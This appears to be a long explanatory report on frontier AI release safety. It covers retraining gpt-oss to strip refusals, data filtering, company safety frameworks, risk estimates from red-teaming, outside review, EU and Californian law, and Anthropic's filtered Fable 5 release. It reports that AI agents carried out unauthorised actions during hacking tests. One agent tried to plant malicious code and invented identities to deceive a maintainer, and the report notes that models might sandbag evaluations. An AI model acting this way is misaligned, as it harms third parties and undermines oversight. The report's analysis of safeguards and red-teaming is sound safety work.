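Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker won't use that version, so they retrained gpt-oss-120b to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another as capable as possible in hacking.

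OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They left out the third danger OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little retraining was unlikely to change that.

The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both subjects. The table shows how the retrained versions did.

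| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with human experts | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | Worse | Better | About equal |
| Little-known laboratory knowledge | One point better | Better than a strong individual, worse than the consensus | About equal to the best |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Worse | Slightly better |
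| Finding faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Professional hacking contests | Three points worse | Not measured | Not measured |

The released version scored zero on the written questions because it refused them all, so testing only for refusals would have made it look harmless.

Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. In five simulated computer networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Better agents would overcome these without training in hacking, so the result offered little reassurance about later models.

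OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the "High" threshold, and the company released the models on August 5, 2025.

The margin in biology was narrow. o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI had already begun treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in July. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the dangerous material OpenAI had filtered out.

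### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as urgent. Among other changes, it added training data on laboratory errors and a new test that models could not have seen before.

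SecureBio also ran its own biology tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

METR (2025) was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of its six urgent recommendations. The sixth asked for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share or justify them. Outsiders can check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but they have to trust OpenAI that both models were below the "High" threshold.

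The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR also points out a case that the threat model omitted. A well-funded biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and release the improved model. A malicious user could then download it without needing the skill or money that OpenAI assumed an attacker would have.

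### The argument from what is already available

OpenAI also asked how much its release would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI had not retrained those other models to be dangerous, so the comparison probably exaggerated any lead gpt-oss had.

This is a sensible way to estimate the harm that one release adds. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who use a small model on a phone to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without an internet connection.

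But each release raises the baseline for the next. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. During the review, two more Chinese models came out, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. These models were strong enough to support OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The next developer could then cite gpt-oss in the same way.

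If every developer accepts a release that scores up to three points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous ability, ten successive releases could raise the best score by 30 points without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

A fixed ceiling would stop this ratchet only if all the leading developers observed it. Once one exceeded it, the others would again argue that holding back their own models protects nobody. That argument is hard to rebut when a company acts alone, which is a reason for governments or groups of developers to set the ceiling.

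Test scores also don't measure some of the things that determine whether people can use a model's abilities. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy the model is to retrain and run, and how often it invents facts. A model that runs on one processor could make an ability available to many more people than an equally capable model that needs a data centre.

### Filtering the training data

If refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b.

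Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for a list of terms associated with biological threats. About 92% of the documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and restores harmless ones, such as ordinary biology articles. The researchers also tested a stricter version that discards every document the word search flags. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

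The filtered models did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as models protected by the best existing methods could resist.

These were small models, and the questions tested harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Even the unfiltered model answered only about half of these four-option questions correctly, compared with a quarter for random guessing. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

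Filtering the training data also failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. The models could use it there, so an agent with a search tool might look up what its training had left out. Another defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this problem. But no combination of defences the researchers tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

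OpenAI's milder filtering had little visible effect. The company removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset may leave many copies of each important fact, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their filter rejected.

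A larger trial came in October 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The company said it had removed hacking material from the training data while keeping general programming skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

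| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but it still scored almost 48 points higher than its predecessor. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than specialised biological facts, because finding a flaw in a program uses many of the same skills as fixing it.

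The timing may also have limited the effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with further training, so it may have kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The scores also don't show how much retraining it would take to recover the lost 9.5 points.

### What developers promise

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This argument compares a release with what is already available, so its strength depends on which models count. By Moonshot's figures, the removals brought K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it. If the frontier includes closed models, the promise is much weaker, because a company could publish a model nearly as capable as one that others keep behind filters.

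Moonshot also argues that open-weight models help defenders, since more organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That is a real benefit, but the same release gives attackers a model that solves 81% of the exploitation tasks.

Other Chinese developers have done less to limit misuse. The nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusals would have stopped casual misuse but not an attacker willing to retrain the model.

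Amazon (2026) released Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on December 1. The company presents open weights as a way for customers to control their AI by running it on their own hardware and adapting it with their own data. This gives them control of the guardrails too, as OpenAI noted when it wrote that those who build on gpt-oss will make their own decisions about safety.

Governments have so far left most of these choices to developers. Mozilla writes that the US government considered banning open models in 2026 but decided against it. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities.

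### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between each open-weight model and the first publicly available closed model that matched its score on a broad index. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's files on November 4, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

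The gap in hacking appears to be longer. The UK AI Security Institute published its estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the research group Epoch AI lists a later one on its *Open-weight models* page.

| Source | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 177 days |
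| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate came out before K3.1 Pro. That model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on Moonshot's hacking test, so the gap may have narrowed again.

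Public tests may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Amazon's figures show the same pattern. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 77.9 to 71.3 on a public programming test, but lost 58.6 to 85.3 on software tasks that Amazon keeps private. However, Amazon chose those tasks, and its own model scored higher on them than any other open-weight model.

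### How long a closed model's guardrails keep an ability scarce

If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, an ability that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 will be in a downloadable model by about June or July 2027. The closed model's filters can only delay misuse of that ability until then.

The delay will be shorter for attackers who can jailbreak the closed model, as AISI's experts did with GPT-5.5, because they won't have to wait for an open-weight one. It will be longer for attackers who can't afford to run a model with trillions of parameters. Developers can also extend the delay by keeping a model private for a while. These estimates don't count that time because they start from public release.

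Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the US and Britain, that it is no longer possible to restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. That may be true over a year or more, but in six months defenders with early access to a model can find and repair many flaws, provided they distribute the repairs quickly.

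Slow distribution of security fixes can be dangerous. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

A delay of a few months probably helps less in biology, where developing a vaccine or extending the screening of DNA orders usually takes longer than fixing software. If open-weight models follow closed ones within months, closed developers' filters can't provide enough time for that work. Open-weight developers' choices about what to leave out of their training data therefore matter more in biology, where filtering also has the best experimental support.

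The spread of open-weight models also affects how strict a closed model's filters should be. Once anyone can download a model with an equivalent ability, filters on that ability prevent less harm but obstruct legitimate work by biologists and security researchers as much as before. The developer of a closed model could then reasonably relax its filters for that ability and keep them for newer ones. It would have to make sure that the open-weight model was equivalent in practice, because models with matching benchmark scores could differ greatly in reliability.

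## The written release rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

A company has a strong incentive to be lenient if it waits until a model is ready to sell before deciding how strict its guardrails should be. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) have each published rules that partly determine in advance how strict the guardrails must be.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all follow the same basic procedure. The company names an ability that could lead to mass harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, the level at which the model would be too dangerous to release without stronger guardrails, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add those guardrails and judge them good enough before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies,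 8 of which also set conditions for halting development.

The rules cover only extreme harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm from Grok's edited photos and from ChatGPT's failures with suicidal users falls far below that level, so the companies handle such problems under other policies.

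### Thresholds, safeguards and decision-makers

The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage; a second threshold covers new kinds of weapon | High: meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work itself | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
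| Hacking | No separate threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or has doubled the pace of AI progress | High: equals a capable engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automates the research | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could replace any Google team working on it |
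| Safeguards against misuse | For biology and chemistry, filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, plus access controls, red-teaming and bounties | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards and a safety case before public release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

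The companies also require protection against theft of the model, because a thief could remove its guardrails.

All three companies measure uplift against a world without today's AI. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world that has no generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing with the best models of 2023. If they compared each model with its current rivals instead, a dangerous model could stay below the threshold because its rivals had become dangerous too.

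A company may also restrict access to a model because of abilities for which it has no written threshold. Anthropic lists no threshold for hacking, but according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), it lets only selected US organisations use Claude Mythos 5.1, partly because of the model's cybersecurity abilities.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence but cannot block a release. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and can decide without it, although the board can reverse their decision. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls Google's governance section "thin" and notes that the company still relies on internal judgement.

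### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that unconditional promise. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry.

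Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on what every leading developer does. It says that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would determine how fast the field moves, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

The change matters least for known biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic still promises to keep or improve its existing protections. It matters more for AI that could automate research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not do much more catastrophic harm with it than without it. Anthropic promises to do specific work itself, such as logging and analysing all critical AI development inside the company, but doesn't guarantee that it will meet this recommendation.

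Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, the situation that motivated the change. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it delayed a model in November 2026.

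In exchange, Anthropic publishes more. Every three to six months it has to release a Risk Report describing its models' dangers and safeguards and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also warns that the reports rely largely on self-reporting and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

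The old rule was easier for outsiders to enforce through public pressure, because releasing a model without the required safeguards would have visibly broken it. A "strong argument" is harder to check, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as one.

Thresholds can also change. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and again in July 2026. Under the July wording, a model that makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been doesn't cross the threshold if the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which a constant pace would not indicate. Still, the company can change the threshold while its own models are approaching it.

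### Three arguments for a release

A developer can argue that its model cannot cause the harm, that the guardrails prevent it, or that the release adds little to existing risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls the first argument an inability safety case and distinguishes it from one based on safeguards.

The inability argument needs tests that bring out the model's full abilities. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, with the best tools available. It still treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound, because people may find better ways to use the model after release. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't show that it falls short of the threshold.

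If a model has the dangerous ability, OpenAI accepts evidence that users cannot get past its refusals, that monitors catch misuse before it does too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. The evidence includes how much effort red-teamers need to succeed, how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a banned user can create undetected. This argument can fail suddenly if someone finds a new universal jailbreak, even after months of favourable results.

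A developer that justifies a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk that release adds, needs evidence about other companies' products. OpenAI will lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival only if it can rigorously confirm that the rival has released a similarly dangerous model. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, if marginal risk is a major factor in a decision. Google lists other companies' public models as one factor in its assessment but sets no comparable conditions.

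The comparison can be wrong if the rival's model is less useful in practice than its test scores suggest. Even when the comparison is right, repeated use of the argument produces the ratchet described in the gpt-oss case. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but doesn't stop the overall level of risk from rising.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

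Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections, which included Constitutional Classifiers and tighter security for the model's files. It applied them because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed that threshold.

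OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached the "High" threshold in biology but treated it as "High", as it did with GPT-5 the next month. OpenAI had described its preparations in June, as its models approached the threshold.

Both companies would leave off the guardrails only if they had evidence that the model was safe enough without them. They did not wait for proof of danger before requiring guardrails. This is sensible because missing filters could contribute to mass deaths, whereas unnecessary filters would obstruct some legitimate biologists until the company relaxed them.

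Precaution also took fairly little extra work in these cases. Anthropic had already spent months developing its classifiers and had tested a version in public. OpenAI applied the same precaution to hacking in December 2025, when it said it was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*).

The "Critical" threshold is more demanding. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches it until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet said what those safeguards would be. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

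In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model, Astra. It was already dealing with an incident in which its agents had compromised another company's systems during a hacking evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, but continued smaller-scale training. It also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

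On September 1, four days after restarting the large training run, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into a working attack that took control of the computer. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on what counts as halting development and specifying safeguards. It slowed down at considerable cost and set new requirements for isolating and monitoring its models. But some training continued while staff were still working out those requirements, and as of August 18 OpenAI had not published the promised revision of its framework. The rule had some effect, but it left OpenAI to decide what safeguards a Critical model needed when it was already developing one.

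OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

The frameworks leave the companies to decide when a risk is "sufficiently" reduced or "acceptable". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate the risk as a number and compare it with a fixed limit.

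Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them despite its guardrails, and the developer records how long each additional answer takes. Banning the red-teamers' accounts would slow the test, so the developer leaves them open and adds the time that a separate team needed to get around a ban.

The developer then estimates how much this delay would discourage real attackers. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and each success does $100 million of damage. Experts estimate how long these people will persist and how likely they are to succeed, with and without an unguarded model. The red team finds that each day's worth of useful answers takes two extra days to get past the guardrails.

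| Days each person persists | People | Success without the model | Success with the unguarded model | Success with the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 | 30 | 0.5% | 6% | 1% |
| 270 | 10 | 3% | 20% | 6% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.45 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

The last column follows from the delay. Someone who spends 90 days on the guarded model makes only 30 days of progress, so their chance of success is what 30 days with the unguarded model would give, or 1%. Clymer and colleagues write this as

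*p*(guarded, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unguarded, *r*/*Q*)

Here *p* is the chance of success after a given time, *r* is the number of requests answered, *Q* is the number a person could make per day without guardrails, and *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading the guardrails. In the example, *r*/*Q* is 30 days and *E*(*r*) is 60 days.

The risk that the model adds is the expected damage with it minus the expected damage without it:

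Unguarded: (4.4 − 0.45) × $100 million = $395 million a year

Guarded: (0.9 − 0.45) × $100 million = $45 million a year

If the developer's limit is $50 million, it can release the guarded model but not the unguarded one.

The estimate would soon go out of date, so Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue after release, including searches for jailbreaks sold online. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to repair the guardrails or restrict access. In their example simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because each attack took sustained effort. They acknowledge that the method is hard to justify where a few requests could cause great harm. The method is therefore easier to apply to a slow biological project than to some kinds of hacking.

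The weakest assumption is that experts can estimate how many people will try and how long they will persist. Suppose 20 people rather than 10 persist for 270 days, and 50 rather than 60 give up after 30 days. The guarded model then adds $75 million a year and exceeds the limit, even though the red team's results are the same. Testing the guardrails cannot show which estimate is right. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" and suggest cautious estimates, but warn that excessive caution would burden developers with false alarms.

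They acknowledge that some of their other assumptions are false. For example, the model treats each attempt as independent, but people can share jailbreaks. If one attacker published a method that removed the delay for everyone, the added risk in the example would eventually rise from $45 million to $395 million. The calculation is still useful because critics can challenge a specific estimate, such as the number of persistent attackers, instead of arguing about whether the safeguards are "sufficient".

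### Who checks the developer

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

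METR's reasoning relies on the inability argument, which will weaken as models improve. METR also doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. But the review showed why access to unpublished material matters, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Government testing also depends on the companies' cooperation. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Institute had previously received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development. It had tried to defeat early versions of their safeguards, and its findings had led Anthropic to change those safeguards.

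The Institute had recently found serious problems with Mythos 5 in the hacking tests mentioned in the Claude Code case. Across 122 runs, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The Institute had disabled the hacking safeguards, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

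Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations doesn't fully explain why it excluded the Institute, because the Institute tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. Neither side has said that their cooperation is over. The Institute could still test Mythos 5.1 later, but any fault it found would already be in a released model.

OpenAI has begun giving some outsiders closer access. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

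The obvious objection to the companies' frameworks is that developers grade themselves while competing for customers and investors. The staff who do the grading also depend on the company. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

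Developers can argue that they know their models best, because they can test versions that don't refuse requests, inspect the training and study how people use the product. When Google assesses whether AI is accelerating research, for example, it uses information about its own progress as well as test results.

Developers do have the information, as the reply says, but that is a better reason to share it than to leave the decision entirely to them. METR took a less favourable view of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing some of the withheld evidence. Outside reviewers don't have to run every test themselves, but they need enough access to check the important ones, freedom to publish their conclusions, and time to do both before the company commits to a release.

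Anthropic's rules guarantee only part of this. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report both covers a model above the company's automated-research threshold and omits information that readers need to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the board and the trust can consider the report before receiving their conclusions.

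### What the law requires

European and Californian law now requires some of what the companies began doing voluntarily. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

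The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Signatories write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

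California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its strictest requirements on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outsiders were involved in it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

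California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These thresholds are far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. Anthropic also handles such requirements in separate documents, so California may not be able to enforce a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

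The US federal government has used executive action, including an order of June 2, 2026. Such an order directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without a vote in Congress. Federal officials already influence some releases. For example, Ticong reports that Mythos 5 was available only to selected US organisations after a government review.

SB 53 lets developers choose their own capability thresholds and doesn't require them to get permission before a release. Under the EU code, developers also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can examine their reasoning and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that doesn't comply with the Act. This is a stronger check on a company that sells in Europe than a promise to its own board.

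## Claude Fable 5: a release that depended on its filters

Anthropic's written policy sets no capability threshold for hacking, but hacking ability affected how the company released its strongest models in 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of security teams and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it hoped to offer similar abilities to all users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

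By June, Anthropic believed it had the safeguards it needed, and it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters on hacking, biology and chemistry, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the hacking filters lifted. Because both were the same model, anyone who fully defeated Fable 5's filters would have the abilities that Anthropic was offering only to those partners.

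| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to Glasswing partners |
| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come out |
| June 12 | The US government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns, a day after the controls end |
| August 7 | Anthropic narrows the biology filter |
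| September 1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come out |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 come out |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a pause on general release of new frontier models |

### What the filters divert

Fable 5's classifiers extend the Constitutional Classifiers described earlier to many more subjects. When one of them detects a restricted request, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and tells the user it has done so. Anthropic chose this fallback because an answer from a good model is more useful than a refusal.

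The classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic worries that a distilled copy could reach the public without any filters.

In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It widened the filter partly because of a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained them for this. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so at launch Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

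For hacking, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block, with four classes of request.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
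| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a penetration test is an attack that a system's owner has authorised to find weaknesses. A penetration tester and a criminal may type identical requests, but only the tester has the owner's permission. No filter can determine that from the text, so Anthropic blocks all such requests from the public and relies on vetting to give professionals access.

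Fable 5 had a larger safety margin than any of Anthropic's earlier models. The margin helps against jailbreaks as well as ordinary classifier mistakes. If a jailbreak gets slightly past the boundary, the attacker reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway and still has to get through the rest of the filter to reach the dangerous ones. However, people with harmless requests near the boundary lose access to the better model.

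Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from other companies' platforms. This lets it look for attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier reading one conversation could miss. The company promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. For businesses that can't let a supplier hold their data, Anthropic later announced a system that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

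### What Anthropic knew at launch

Anthropic ran a set of offensive hacking tasks and found that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test, so it measured only whether they detected openly hostile work. An outside partner then sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

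Attackers who can invent their own methods are a harder test. Testers in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. This is modest evidence, because if they found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, which covered a different subject, they would still find none in 1,000 hours about 76% of the time.

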